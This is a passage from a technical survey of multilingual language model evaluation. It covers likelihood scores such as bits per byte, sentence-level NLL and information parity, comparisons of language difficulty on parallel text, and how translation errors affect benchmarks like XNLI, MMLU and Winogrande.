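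The theorem also applies to ATLAS, in which Longpre and colleagues compared monolingual and multilingual vocabularies using a loss designed not to depend on the vocabulary. No loss can be neutral in all three ways, so some of the disadvantage they attribute to multilingual vocabularies may come from their choice of loss.

### What bits per byte can settle

Bits per byte still measures how many bits a model and its tokenizer together need to encode a text, and Schaeffer and Koyejo accept that it does this well. A developer choosing between two finished models gets the tokenizer along with the network, so if the Finnish model predicts Finnish text better partly because its vocabulary suits Finnish, that advantage should count. The score is misleading as evidence that one network learned more, that one training method is better, or that multilingual training itself does harm.

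Chang and colleagues compared their monolingual Goldfish models, which have at most 125 million parameters, with four multilingual models of 4.5 to 10 billion parameters on sentences translated into 204 languages. They scored each sentence by the total negative log-likelihood (NLL) of its second half given the first, so that the multilingual models could identify the language before being scored. The sentences in each language were the same for every model, so dividing the totals by the number of bytes would not have changed the ranking.

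The small monolingual models did better than all four multilingual ones in 98 of the 204 languages. They beat the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM in 32 of the 46 languages that both covered, and the 10-billion-parameter MaLA-500 in 111 of 175. They beat the 7.5-billion-parameter XGLM in only 2 of 30, but XGLM covers fewer languages, most of which have plenty of text.

This is good evidence about which of these models best predicts text in a given language, but weaker evidence that multilingual training is harmful, because some of each Goldfish model's lead may come from its 50,000-entry vocabulary, which was made for its own language.

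Chang and colleagues also built bigram models, which predict each token from the one before it using counts. These beat BLOOM in 20 of 46 languages, but their vocabularies were also made for each language, so the tokenizer may have helped. Goldfish beat the bigram models in all 202 languages compared. Both use the same tokenizer and training text, so the difference must be due to the network.

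## Can a likelihood score show which languages a model handles best?

We can use bits per byte to compare two models on the same Finnish text, but not to compare one model's Finnish with its English. The Finnish and English texts may cover different subjects, and even a faithful translation differs in length from the original. Since at least 2018, researchers have tried to solve this problem by using texts with the same meaning, and in 2026 two groups reached opposite conclusions about whether that works.

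### The same sentence in English and Russian

Suppose a multilingual model assigns a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 60 bits to both an English sentence and its Russian translation. The English sentence has 40 characters. The Russian one has 45, of which 40 are Cyrillic letters that take two bytes each and 5 are spaces. The model's tokenizer has few Russian words in its vocabulary, so it splits the Russian sentence into 25 tokens, compared with 10 for the English one.

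| | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 40 | 45 |
| Bytes | 40 | 85 |
| Tokens | 10 | 25 |
| Total NLL in bits | 60 | 60 |
| Bits per token | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Perplexity | 64 | 5.3 |
| Bits per byte | 1.50 | 0.71 |
| Bits per character | 1.50 | 1.33 |

The model gave both sentences the same probability, but Russian looks easier on every score that divides by length. Perplexity is the most misleading here because the tokenizer's poor coverage of Russian produced the extra tokens.

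Sentence-level negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the total for a whole sentence, not divided by its length. Comparing it between languages requires parallel text and the assumption that a sentence and its translation contain the same information. Under that assumption, a model that handled both languages equally well would need about the same number of bits for each version. The same comparison works for parallel paragraphs or documents.

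### Where the method came from

Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018), in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, objected to bits per character because it depends on spelling. Czech and German share a word for a coup, spelled *puč* in Czech and *Putsch* in German. If two models each need 12 bits for the word, the Czech model scores 4 bits per character and the German model 2.

Their alternative was bits per English character:

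BPEC = NLL of the sentence in bits / number of characters in its English translation

BPEC divides every language's total by the same English character count, so it ranks languages in the same order as sentence-level NLL. Dividing only makes the numbers independent of sentence length, and any other language's character count could replace the English one.

Cotterell and colleagues trained small models on the same European Parliament speeches in 21 languages. One model, a neural network that predicted text one character at a time, needed 0.78 bits per character for French and 0.85 for English, so French looked easier. But the French translations are longer than the English text. When the total bits for each language were divided by the number of characters in the English version (BPEC), French scored 0.92 and English 0.85. English and Danish had the lowest BPEC, and Hungarian had the highest,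 at 1.09.

They suspected that inflection made some languages harder. An English noun has two forms, while a Turkish one has at least twelve. As a rough measure, they counted the grammatical categories that each language marks on its words, which gave 6 for English and 198 for Finnish. This count had a rank correlation of 0.59 with BPEC. When they replaced every word with its dictionary form and retrained the models, the correlation disappeared. The BPEC for Finnish fell from 1.05 to 0.79, below that for English, which fell only from 0.85 to 0.83.

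The result has two possible explanations. Finnish endings may carry information that English leaves out, in which case Finnish sentences need more bits however good the model is. Or the endings may be predictable from the rest of the sentence, but the models failed to learn the pattern. Cotterell and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, and the same ambiguity affects every later use of the method.

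### Sixty-nine languages

The European Parliament's languages are mostly related to one another. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, therefore added 106 Bible translations in 62 languages, which brought the total to 69. Bibles do not all contain the same verses, and adding up the bits would reward a translation that lacks some long ones. To avoid this, they used a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that here separates the effect of each sentence from the effect of each language:

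y = n × exp(d) × exp(ε)

Here y is the number of bits the language model needs for one sentence in one language, n is the amount of information in the sentence's content, which is the same for all its translations, d is the difficulty of the language, and ε is random variation. If a verse has n = 50, a language with a difficulty of 0 needs about 50 bits for it and one with a difficulty of 0.2 needs about 61. The method estimates all the values of n and d together, so a language isn't rated easier because it is missing a long verse and has a smaller total. A refined version also makes the random variation proportionally smaller for longer sentences, since lucky and unlucky word choices tend to cancel out.

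Mielke and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier link between inflection and difficulty. On the parliamentary speeches, the rank correlation between a language's count of grammatical categories and its new difficulty estimate was only 0.09 for token-based models and 0.11 for character-based models. Finnish had become much easier with better-tuned models, and they suspected that a few outliers like it had produced the earlier result. Among the Bibles, neither word order nor whether a language favors prefixes or suffixes made a significant difference.

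Simpler properties of the text predicted difficulty better. For models that read characters, longer texts were harder. For models that read tokens built with byte-pair encoding, languages with more distinct words in the training text were harder, perhaps because a Bible has too few examples of each word. Mielke and colleagues concede that the original claim about inflection may still be true. In the parliamentary speeches, the number of distinct words correlates at 0.69 with the count of grammatical categories.

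The ranking also depended on the kind of model. German was hardest for both character-level and token-level models, but almost every other language changed rank between the two. The "difficulty" of a language in these studies therefore depends on the model and its tokenizer as well as the language.

#### Is translated text easier to predict?

Most sentences in any parallel collection are translations. Translation scholars long held that translationese, the unnatural style common in translated text, is simpler than ordinary writing. If translationese is also easier to predict, languages with more original text in the collection would look harder to model than they are.

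The parliamentary records give the original language of each speech, so Mielke and colleagues could split each language into original and translated sentences. In eight languages, the originals were harder to predict by 0.027 on average, or nearly 3% more bits. But the models had trained mostly on translations. When they trained models on equal parts of both, in ten languages, the gap fell to −0.004, with an uncertainty of 0.022. Translated text differed from original text but was no easier for a model to predict.

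### Information parity and mean reciprocal rank

Two other scores are common in recent work. Information parity, which Tsvetkov and Kipnis proposed in 2024, is a ratio of sentence totals:

information parity = NLL of the English version / NLL of the version in the other language

In the example above, Russian scores 60/60 = 1. If the Russian sentence had taken 80 bits, it would score 0.75. Higher scores are better, and information parity ranks a set of texts in the same order as sentence-level NLL does.

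The ratio can also rise when the model gets worse at English. Suppose a model needs 60 bits for an English sentence and 80 for its Finnish translation, and a developer trains it further on Finnish alone until it needs 72 bits for each. Information parity rises from 0.75 to 1, partly because the model forgot some English. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) avoids this by taking the English figure from one fixed model, the largest English one in the study. With the original 60 bits as the fixed reference, the Finnish score would rise only to 0.83.

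Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends on the rank of the correct token, not the size of its probability. For each prediction, the model ranks its vocabulary from most to least probable, and the prediction scores 1 divided by the correct token's rank. MRR is the average of these scores. If the correct tokens rank first, second and fourth, the MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or 0.58. A correct token ranked first scores 1 whether the model gave it a probability of 0.9 or 0.02.

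A model can have a higher MRR than another and still do worse on a task. *Tokenization Impacts Multilingual Language Modeling* (Limisiewicz, Balhar and Mareček, 2023), which introduced MRR for multilingual models, compared small encoders trained on six languages with different tokenizers of the same total size. The encoder with a tokenizer called Unigram had a higher MRR than the one with a byte-pair tokenizer (42.0% against 35.6%) but a lower score in part-of-speech tagging (57.1 against 68.9). Its MRR was probably higher because Unigram's tokens were shorter and fewer of them were in regular use in each language, so the right token had fewer competitors. Across 20 languages, MRR had a correlation of −0.91 with average token length. However, the encoder whose tokenizer reserved a separate part of the vocabulary for each language had both the best MRR and the best tagging score of the four.

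### Does wording decide the result?

In January 2026, Poelman and de Lhoneux challenged the assumption behind all of these scores in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*. Parallel text holds the meaning constant, but a likelihood measures how probable the words are, and two sentences with the same meaning can differ greatly in probability. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* had already illustrated the problem with invented perplexities. A Spanish sentence asking whether someone plays chess scores 20, while the English translations "Do you know how to play chess" and "Can you play chess" score 22 and 18, so the choice of translation decides which language looks easier.

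To see how often this happens in real data, Poelman and de Lhoneux used about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four German versions by human translators. Two were independent translations, and the other two reworded those translations as much as possible. They scored the sentences with English and German models trained on the parliamentary speeches, and with one multilingual model trained on 21 languages. They called a sentence consistent if the English score was lower than all four German scores or higher than all four. Otherwise, which language scored better would depend on which German version was used.

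By average NLL per token, 47% of the sentences were inconsistent when scored with the monolingual models and 51% when scored with the multilingual one. By bits per character and MRR, 50% to 52% were inconsistent.

If English and German were equally hard and the five scores for each sentence were random draws from the same distribution, the English score would be the highest or lowest of the five 40% of the time, and the sentence would be inconsistent the other 60%. A rate near 50% is therefore roughly what one would expect for two languages of similar difficulty. It shows that a single sentence is weak evidence of which language is easier, but researchers compare averages over whole test sets.

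With the monolingual models, English averaged a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 6.91 per token and the four German versions averaged between 6.43 and 6.64, so German looked easier in all four. Poelman and de Lhoneux then re-sorted the German versions, putting the lowest-scoring version of each sentence in one test set, the next lowest in a second, and so on. The sentences in each new set still had the same meanings as the English ones, but the easiest set averaged 5.89 and the hardest 7.23, so German looked easier than English in the first and harder in the second. The same happened with every score they tried and with the multilingual model.

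Poelman and de Lhoneux also trained monolingual models on United Nations documents in six languages, and the ranking of the languages depended on the score. French had a lower NLL per token than English, but it was the hardest of the six by BPEC and information parity because French translations are lengthy. They concluded that comparing two models on the same text can be fair, but that comparing languages requires strong assumptions.

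However, the "NLL" in these experiments is the average per token, so the results do not directly test the total NLL of a sentence. The argument about wording applies to that total too.

### Which scores follow the length of the text?

*Apples to Apples?* (August 2026) defends the sentence total and offers a different explanation for why scores disagree. It argues that each score divides by something that varies between languages for reasons unrelated to model quality.

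The researchers scored their 50 small monolingual models on three sets of parallel sentences, including FLORES-200, which professionals translated into more than 200 languages. They then measured each score's rank correlation with text length, counted in the unit the score divides by. The table shows the results for FLORES-200.

| Score | Length in | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per character | characters | −0.81 |
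| Bits per byte | bytes | −0.94 |
| Perplexity | tokens | −0.93 |
| NLL per token | tokens | −0.93 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | tokens | +0.89 |
| Sentence-level NLL | characters | −0.38 |
| Sentence-level NLL | bytes | +0.14 |
| Sentence-level NLL | tokens | −0.19 |

In the first five rows, longer text went with better scores. (MRR has a positive sign because a higher MRR is better.) Chinese, which needs few characters, came last in both bits per byte and bits per character. The models with the smallest vocabularies got the best token-based scores in every language, because a small vocabulary splits the text into more tokens and leaves the model fewer candidates to choose from. Six larger models of English, Chinese and Arabic, trained on about 400 million words per language, behaved the same way.

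The last three correlations are not statistically significant. But with only ten languages, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the −0.38 for characters could reflect a moderate relationship. The contrast with −0.81 and −0.94 is still large enough to show that the sentence total depends much less on length than the other scores do.

This is also evidence against Shani and colleagues' recommendation to report scores per character or per morpheme (the smallest meaningful part of a word) to escape the effects of tokenization. Scores per character do escape those effects within one language, but between languages they replace bias from the tokenizer with bias from the writing system.

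The tokenizer also affects the sentence total, since even untrained models assign different totals to the same text if their vocabularies differ. In these experiments, this effect was small compared with the differences that dividing the total introduces.

### Testing the two positions

#### Paraphrases and translations

*Apples to Apples?* repeats the German experiment without the two reworded versions, keeping only the two independent translations, and adds sentence-level NLL to the scores. As before, the researchers built one German set from the easier version of each sentence and another from the harder version.

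English was easier than all four German sets by sentence-level NLL at every vocabulary size. With perplexity, NLL per token and MRR, the result depended on the German set, especially with vocabularies of about 33,000 entries or more. Bits per byte and bits per character were as stable as sentence-level NLL but ranked the languages differently. A stable score can evidently still be wrong if its stability comes from the number of letters a language uses.

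*Apples to Apples?* leaves out the rewordings because a paraphrase need not contain the same information. "Can you play chess?" might be a question about whether a board is available, while "Do you know how to play chess?" is about knowledge of the rules. A person asked to reword a sentence as much as possible has more freedom than a translator, who has to stay close to the source.

This argument is reasonable but incomplete. *Apples to Apples?* accepts that translations can also differ in the information they contain, and that the easiest German set might have scored below English if the paraphrases had been included. The stable result therefore comes from a milder test, because it leaves out the two versions designed to be unusual, and the lowest of two scores is usually higher than the lowest of four.

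#### Averaging and sorting

A model may assign a higher probability to one translation of a sentence than to another. In a normal test set, these differences go in both directions and average out over enough sentences. They would not average out if each translation were chosen for its high probability under the model being tested, but nobody would build a test set that way. *Apples to Apples?* checked how many sentences are enough by drawing samples of various sizes, 15 times each. The ranking of English and German was unstable with 1 to 100 sentences and settled at around 500. FLORES-200 has about 2,000 sentences, which is enough by that standard.

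The sorted sets still show how much wording could matter. In the monolingual models of Poelman and de Lhoneux, the easiest and hardest German sets were 1.34 apart per token, while English was only 0.27 to 0.48 above the four original versions. The comparison could reverse because the gap between the languages was smaller than the spread between wordings. Sorting would not have reversed a much larger gap.

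Translators have habits, though, and a habit affects every sentence in the same direction. Among the Bibles that Mielke and colleagues studied, the 11 German translations had a standard deviation in difficulty of about 0.05 with token-based models, as did the 11 French ones, compared with 0.076 for all 106 Bibles in all languages. Each of these estimates uses thousands of verses, so a bigger sample would not remove the differences between translators. Bibles may be an extreme case, as their language ranges from archaic to modern. For a collection of test sentences with four English translations each, the standard deviation was only 0.01 with token-based models and 0.03 with character-based ones.

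Judging by these numbers, a single parallel test set can probably establish large differences between languages but not small ones. If a model needs 2% more bits for Danish than for Swedish, a different translator's wording might reverse the order, but wording is very unlikely to explain a model needing twice as many bits for Khmer as for English.

#### Is the amount of training text a fair yardstick?

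A score that compares how well a model handles different languages is hard to validate, because nobody knows the true ranking. *Apples to Apples?* uses the amount of training text in each language as a stand-in. If a model was trained on far more English than Arabic, it should be better at English, and a good score should reflect that.

About 31% of the training text for the multilingual model BLOOM was English and 18% was Chinese, with a little Arabic and essentially no Russian. Yet of these four languages, Russian scored best on perplexity and negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token, and Chinese scored worst on bits per byte and bits per character. Only sentence-level NLL ranked the languages by how much training text each had.

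GPT-2, an English-only model, shows why perplexity fails so badly. The table gives its FLORES-200 results, with sentence totals converted to bits. The last column is its accuracy on grammar tests, where guessing gives 50%.

| Language | Perplexity | Sentence-level NLL in bits | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.8 | 143 | 97% |
| Chinese | 32.8 | 401 | 54% |
| Russian | 9.5 | 359 | 43% |
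| Arabic | 12.2 | 362 | 50% |

GPT-2's perplexity is worst for English, although English is the only one of the four languages whose grammar it has learned to any degree. The published figures imply that its tokenizer splits an average Russian sentence into about 110 tokens and an English one into about 25. Tokens that short are easy to predict. If each token were a single Russian letter, a model that gave all 33 letters equal probability would have a perplexity of 33, which is better than GPT-2's score for English.

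These checks are convincing evidence against perplexity, but weaker evidence for the sentence total, because the languages they compare have extremely different amounts of training text. A score that can separate a language with a third of the data from one with none may still fail to rank Polish and Czech correctly. When the differences are moderate, the amount of text is also only a loose guide to how well a model handles a language, because the other languages in the training mixture have an effect too, as Longpre and colleagues found in ATLAS.

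For several other models, including Llama and Qwen, the full composition of the training text is not public, so the researchers checked only whether the language named as dominant in the documentation came first. That language is usually English, which tends to have a low sentence total anyway. English shared first place in the experiment by Cotterell and colleagues, where every language had the same speeches to learn from. The sentence-level NLL might therefore pass this test even if it were biased towards English.

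#### Do translations carry equal information?

Comparing sentence-level NLL across languages is fair only if a sentence and its translation contain about the same amount of information. *Apples to Apples?* notes that linguists have found evidence for and against this. It defends the measure by arguing that any remaining differences reflect the languages themselves, not engineers' arbitrary choices, and that every comparison between languages has the same limitation.

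Grammar gives a reason to expect some differences. Mielke and colleagues point out that English speakers can hardly avoid saying whether a noun is singular or plural, but may leave out how they know something. Other languages have different requirements. If the target language's grammar requires a detail missing from the source, the translator has to supply it, and the model needs bits to predict it. The endings that Cotterell and colleagues removed from Finnish accounted for about a quarter of its bits, and nobody has established how many of those bits were new information.

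When a model needs 10% more bits for Finnish than for English, it may be worse at Finnish, or the Finnish sentences may contain 10% more information. The defence in *Apples to Apples?* holds if the question is which score engineering distorts least. It does not help identify which languages a model has learned badly, because both causes produce the same number.

Comparing two models on the same sentences removes much of this problem. Suppose model A has an information parity of 0.80 in Finnish and model B has 0.70. Both models had to predict any extra information in the Finnish sentences, so it cannot explain why B falls further behind its own English. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* (2025) uses information parity this way to compare models from Chinese and Western developers on a revised version of FLORES-200, with English as the reference because all the models are good at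 it. If B were unusually strong in English, its ratio in every other language would fall, so the Finnish sentence totals are worth reporting alongside the ratio.

Such comparisons also depend on the choice of sentences. In *Apples to Apples?*, languages changed rank between the three test sets more often under sentence-level NLL than under the other scores. The researchers count this as a strength of sentence-level NLL, because the other scores are stable due to text lengths that hardly change between test sets. But it also makes the rankings harder to use in practice, since a model may predict Turkish news well and Turkish film subtitles badly, and a ranking from one set of translated sentences applies only to text of that kind.

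## What does translation do to a benchmark?

Word choice can make a translated sentence look easier or harder to predict. Translation can do more damage to a benchmark with right and wrong answers, because one mistranslated word may leave a question with no correct answer. Even so, most multilingual benchmarks are translations.

### How developers make translated benchmarks

XNLI, released in 2018, consists of 7,500 English sentence pairs and professional translations of them. Each pair is a premise followed by a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). XCOPA, released in 2020, consists of translations of COPA, an English test of everyday cause and effect, into 11 languages.

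In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) give two reasons why developers like to translate benchmarks. Developers can hire translation services instead of finding people to write and label questions in every language. They also get the same items in every language, which is necessary for comparisons between languages.

Human translation is expensive for a test like MMLU, which has 14,042 test questions in 57 subjects, so most translated versions rely on software. Okapi used ChatGPT for 26 languages, and EU20 used the commercial translation service DeepL for 20 official languages of the European Union. Global-MMLU used Google Translate for 42 languages, and people corrected only about a fifth of the text. OpenAI used human translators for its version, MMMLU.

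The method that takes the least work is to translate each type of sentence only once per language. *Multilingual LAMA* (2021) tests factual knowledge in 53 languages this way. It translates templates such as "[X] was born in [Y]" and fills in the names from databases.

### What goes wrong

#### Changed meaning

*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) lists questions that a model answered correctly in English but incorrectly in translation. In a French MMLU question about morality, the option "Wrong" became *faux*, which means false. In a Danish science question, a shorter stopping distance became a shorter stopping time. In a Slovenian arithmetic problem, the unit changed from feet to metres, which made the calculation wrong.

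Answer options are especially easy to mistranslate because they are short and give the translator little context. In the Icelandic version of the reading test Belebele, the correct answer to one question is the country Turkey, but the option says *kalkúnn*, the bird. In a Ukrainian MMLU item, "Only I", where I is a Roman numeral, became "only me". In OpenAI's Chinese MMMLU, two history items out of a sample of 228 are entirely different questions from their English counterparts.

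Some errors come from the English original. A question in ARC, a school science test, has "terrestrial plants" where it should have "terrestrial planets", and the German translation repeats the mistake.

#### Grammar that gives the answer away

Winogrande asks a model to fill a blank with one of two nouns. In one item, people worry that wine will ruin the bed and the blanket, but the ___ was not ruined. English grammar allows either noun. In Ukrainian, a past-tense verb agrees with its subject in gender, and *bed* is neuter while *blanket* is feminine. Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026), in *Recovered in Translation*, found a translation of this item with a neuter verb, so a model can choose the correct answer, *bed*, through grammar alone.

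The same mechanism can also make the correct answer look wrong. When software translates the question and the options separately, it has to guess the gender of any adjective or verb that depends on a word in the other part. A wrong guess makes the correct option ungrammatical. Translating the parts separately can therefore raise or lower scores.

#### Unnatural phrasing

Templates can produce ungrammatical sentences in languages where words change form depending on the words around them. In Russian, "was born" has a masculine and a feminine form. The template uses the masculine one, so the sentence about the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya has the wrong verb form. City names also usually need a different ending after "in", but the database supplies only the dictionary form.

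### Lost word overlap in XNLI

XNLI's translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately. If both English sentences mentioned a committee, for example, a Spanish translator could write *comité* in one and *comisión* in the other. Both translations would be correct, but the Spanish pair would share fewer words than the English pair.

This matters because models trained on such data tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. Artetxe and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R on English pairs and tested it on data where a third of the pairs in every language are entailments. The model predicted entailment for 32.4% of the English pairs but only 27.0% of the translated ones, for which it predicted neutral too often.

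They then reproduced this defect in the training data by machine-translating each English sentence into Finnish and back, handling premises and hypotheses separately. Fine-tuning XLM-R on this data instead of the original English raised its average accuracy over XNLI's 15 languages from 81.0% to 83.2%. Fine-tuning on the Finnish translations gave 83.4%, with gains in languages as distant from Finnish as Swahili and Urdu.

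To check whether the model had become better at the task, Artetxe and colleagues built a control set of 2,490 pairs in which native speakers wrote the hypotheses in Spanish. Professional translators then put the pairs into English. The altered training data made no clear difference on the Spanish originals (80.8% to 81.4%, against 81.0%) and helped only on translated tests.

The control set also reverses the usual gap between languages. The table shows the accuracy of XLM-R, fine-tuned on the original English pairs.

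| Test | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI, written in English | 90.5% | 85.5% |
| Control set, written in Spanish | 77.5% | 81.0% |

The model did better in whichever language the test was originally written in, even when it had been fine-tuned in another language. Artetxe and colleagues concluded that XNLI overstates how much XLM-R's performance drops from English to other languages.

The English scores may be too high, rather than the scores in other languages too low, because judging entailment by shared words is a shortcut. Artetxe and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Training on back-translated data made XLM-R rely less on shared words, but its accuracy on a separate test of opposites fell from 78.4% to 60.6%, so it did not get better at inference in general.

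The finding also bears on the XNLI experiment by Conneau and colleagues, in which a German BERT beat a seven-language model by 5 points. Only the German BERT had learned the task from machine-translated examples. Training on such examples added about 2 points in the experiments of Artetxe and colleagues.

The question-answering benchmarks XQuAD and MLQA hardly show the effect when the model reads the questions in the target language. Their translators saw each question together with the text that answers it, so they could keep the wording consistent.

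### How many points translation errors cost

A wrong answer to a translated question can have several causes. The translation may be faulty, the English original may be faulty, or the model may not know the answer in any language. Thellmann and colleagues separated these causes statistically. They used questions from the MMLU, ARC and school mathematics sections of EU20, in 651 combinations of question and language, and the answers of eight models. Their formula estimates the chance that a model answers a translated question correctly:

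P(correct) = σ(β₁T + β₂S + β₃E + C)

T is 1 if the translation contains an error, S is 1 if the English source has a fault, and E is 1 if the same model solved the English version. C adjusts for the language, the dataset and the model, and σ turns the sum into a probability.

Four language models independently marked the translation errors, since 651 texts are a lot for human experts to check. A faulty translation lowered the chance of a correct answer by 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on which model marked the errors. Among questions that the tested model had solved in English, the drop was 6.1 to 10.7 points. For errors in the English source, the drop was about 3.5 points, and that estimate was mostly within the range of chance.

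GPT-5.2, the best of the four annotators, found at least one error in the items behind 63% of the translated answers. Based on its annotations, scores are an estimated 6.8 points lower on faulty items, which lowers the overall score by about 4.3 points. A model that scores 4 points lower on the translated benchmark than on the English one may therefore be no worse in the other language.

The estimate has two weaknesses. First, GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately with professional translators about where the errors were, with an F1 of 0.55 on a sample of 225 items. Second, the result is a correlation, and questions that are hard to translate may also be hard for a model in ways that a right-or-wrong score on the English version does not capture.

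The loss could be larger in smaller languages, where translation software is weaker. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) read samples from 12 Icelandic benchmarks and labelled each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. None of the three annotators found a valid item among 250 from a machine-translated HellaSwag. Fewer than 10% of the MMLU items were valid, though that sample had only 28. One ARC question consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" 399 times in a row.

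The translation procedure mattered as well as the software. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced two Icelandic versions of ARC. In one, 20% of the sampled items were valid and 37% were severely flawed. In the other, 55% were valid and 7% were severely flawed. Even the better version replaces foreign names with Icelandic ones, which turned Louis Pasteur into Louis Guðmundsson in a question about his treatment of milk. The Icelandic Winogrande, which people translated and adapted, had no severely flawed items in the sample.

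Ingimundarson and colleagues did not measure how the flaws affect scores. A model can often guess what a clumsy question means, so it might correctly answer some of the poorly translated questions they labeled "severely flawed". The annotators also knew which benchmarks were machine-translated, which may have made them stricter.

### Do leftover English cues raise scores?

Translations may also make a test easier. A Chinese question that follows English word order and phrasing might suit a model trained mostly on English. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, point out that two effects are mixed together in any translated score:

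translated score − score on a natural version = gain from English cues − loss from translation errors

Nobody can observe the natural version directly, so they tried four indirect measurements on Chinese benchmarks.

The first study compared original English questions with versions translated into Chinese and back. Three OpenAI models scored 2.2 points higher on the originals, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 4.4. One of the three often returned no readable answer. Without it, the gap was 1.5 points and the interval included zero. Back-translation also adds errors, so even a real gap would overstate the effect of the cues.

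The second had a language model rate 30 questions on how visible their English source was. The ratings did not predict which questions were easier for the models, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

The third compared MMMLU, which is translated, with the Chinese part of INCLUDE, a collection of questions from real regional exams. The three OpenAI models did about equally well on both. Two of the three Chinese models, DeepSeek's and Qwen's, scored 7.8 and 12.5 points lower on MMMLU. The two tests contain different questions, so the Chinese models may simply know Chinese exams better.

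Lin and colleagues had a language model rewrite 119 translated questions in more natural Chinese while keeping their content. Five models gained 2.5 points on average, with an interval from −1.7 to +7.1. Lin and colleagues give more weight to the difference between items with "high residue" of English, where scores rose by 10.3 points, and items with low residue, where scores fell by 1.5.

However, they defined these groups by scores rather than by reading the text. A high-residue item is one that all three OpenAI models solved in English and at least one failed in Chinese. A low-residue item is one that all three solved in both languages. Those three models' scores could only stay the same or fall on the low-residue items but had room to rise on the high-residue items, so some of the contrast would appear even if the rewriting had no effect.

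If the gain from rewriting is real, unnatural Chinese lowers scores, which goes against the worry that prompted the study. The evidence that English cues raise scores is weak, at least for Chinese. Leaked answers, as in the Ukrainian Winogrande, are a clearer example of translation inflating scores.

### Repairs

#### Translating whole sentences

In *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, Semenov and Sennrich (2025) replaced the templates of *Multilingual LAMA* with whole translated sentences. They filled in each English template before running it through Google Translate, so that verbs and endings could agree with the names. They then tested whether Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, ranked the correct name above up to 50 wrong ones.

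| Language | Filled templates | Whole sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 51.2% | 58.6% |
| Czech | 57.9% | 67.0% |
| Ukrainian | 48.8% | 52.5% |
| Croatian | 70.7% | 70.4% |

Scores also rose in five non-Slavic languages. The facts tested differ between languages, so scores can't be compared across rows. Within a row the facts are the same, so the 9-point gain in Czech means that the templates had kept the model from retrieving many facts it could otherwise produce.

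#### Native speakers

For *BenchMAX*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) machine-translated tests into 16 languages. For nearly all tasks, three native speakers then corrected each item independently. Corrections that failed automatic checks went back for another round, and GPT-4o-mini chose the final version. A fourth person was originally meant to choose, but tended to pick whichever version came first.

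Some tasks need more than a good translation. One prompt asks for an advertisement that avoids the words "mileage" and "fuel", and a program checks the answer for them. When the prompt is translated, the program must check for the exact words that the translation forbids. Huang and colleagues put markers around such words before translation so that they could find them afterwards.

The table shows the effect on the average scores of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

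| Task | Google Translate | GPT-4o-mini | BenchMAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 66.9 | 53.5 | 76.2 |
| Completing code | 47.8 | 68.2 | 69.7 |
| Science questions | 33.7 | 35.1 | 35.8 |
| Choosing the right tool | 23.0 | 43.7 | 44.3 |

GPT-4o-mini did badly on the first task because it sometimes carried out the instructions instead of translating them. On the other three tasks, the full procedure with human editing improved on its plain translation by at most 1.5 points. For ordinary questions, most of the improvement over Google Translate came from using a better translator.

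#### Automated checks

*MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 61 languages and 3.9 million items, too many for people to edit. GPT-4o translated each question as one block, with tags marking its parts, then translated the result back into English and rated how well the meaning had survived. It also checked for leftover English and for content that depends on culture. Items that still failed in any language were removed from all 61, so that every language kept the same questions. This cut the collection by 9.5%.

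Human raters compared a sample of *MuBench*'s MMLU items with OpenAI's human translations. On a five-point scale for how well the translation preserved the meaning, *MuBench* averaged 4.71 and OpenAI's version 4.74. Chinese was the exception, with 3.85 for *MuBench* and 4.31 for OpenAI's version.

Yet the Ukrainian item with the bed and the blanket comes from *MuBench*. Translating the question and options together does not prevent this kind of leak, because a translator who understands the sentence will choose the verb form whose gender matches the right answer. Back-translation cannot reveal the leak either, because the English verb has no gender.

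Yukhymenko and colleagues fixed this item by printing the verb with all its possible endings. Their pipeline also generates several translations of each question. In one version, a model merges them into a single text. In another, it ranks them several times, rotating their order because models tend to favour certain positions, and then corrects the winner. Some position bias remained. With five candidates, an impartial ranking would give each position an average rank of about 3, but the second position averaged 2.1 and the last 3.9.

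Across up to eight languages, four mid-sized models scored higher on the new translations than on older ones, by an average of 3.4 points on Winogrande, 2.4 on ARC, 1.6 on HellaSwag and 0.9 on MMLU. In Bulgarian, which had an earlier professional translation, the models did better on the professional Winogrande by 0.7 to 3.5 points, but worse on the professional ARC and HellaSwag.

Huang et al. and Yukhymenko et al. both treat higher scores as a sign of better translation. This is reasonable when the questions were mistranslated, but a leaked answer also raises scores. Having readers check the translations gives better evidence, though even perfectly translated questions may be about things that matter little to speakers of the language.

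### Does translation change the order of models?

Thellmann and colleagues used their formula to predict each model's score if the translations had no errors. The predicted scores were 1 to 4.6 points higher than the actual ones, and the order of the models hardly changed. The researchers concluded that translation errors lower all models' scores by roughly the same amount. But the formula has a single term for translation errors, shared by all models, so it cannot show whether the errors affect some models more than others. The order stayed stable partly because of this assumption.

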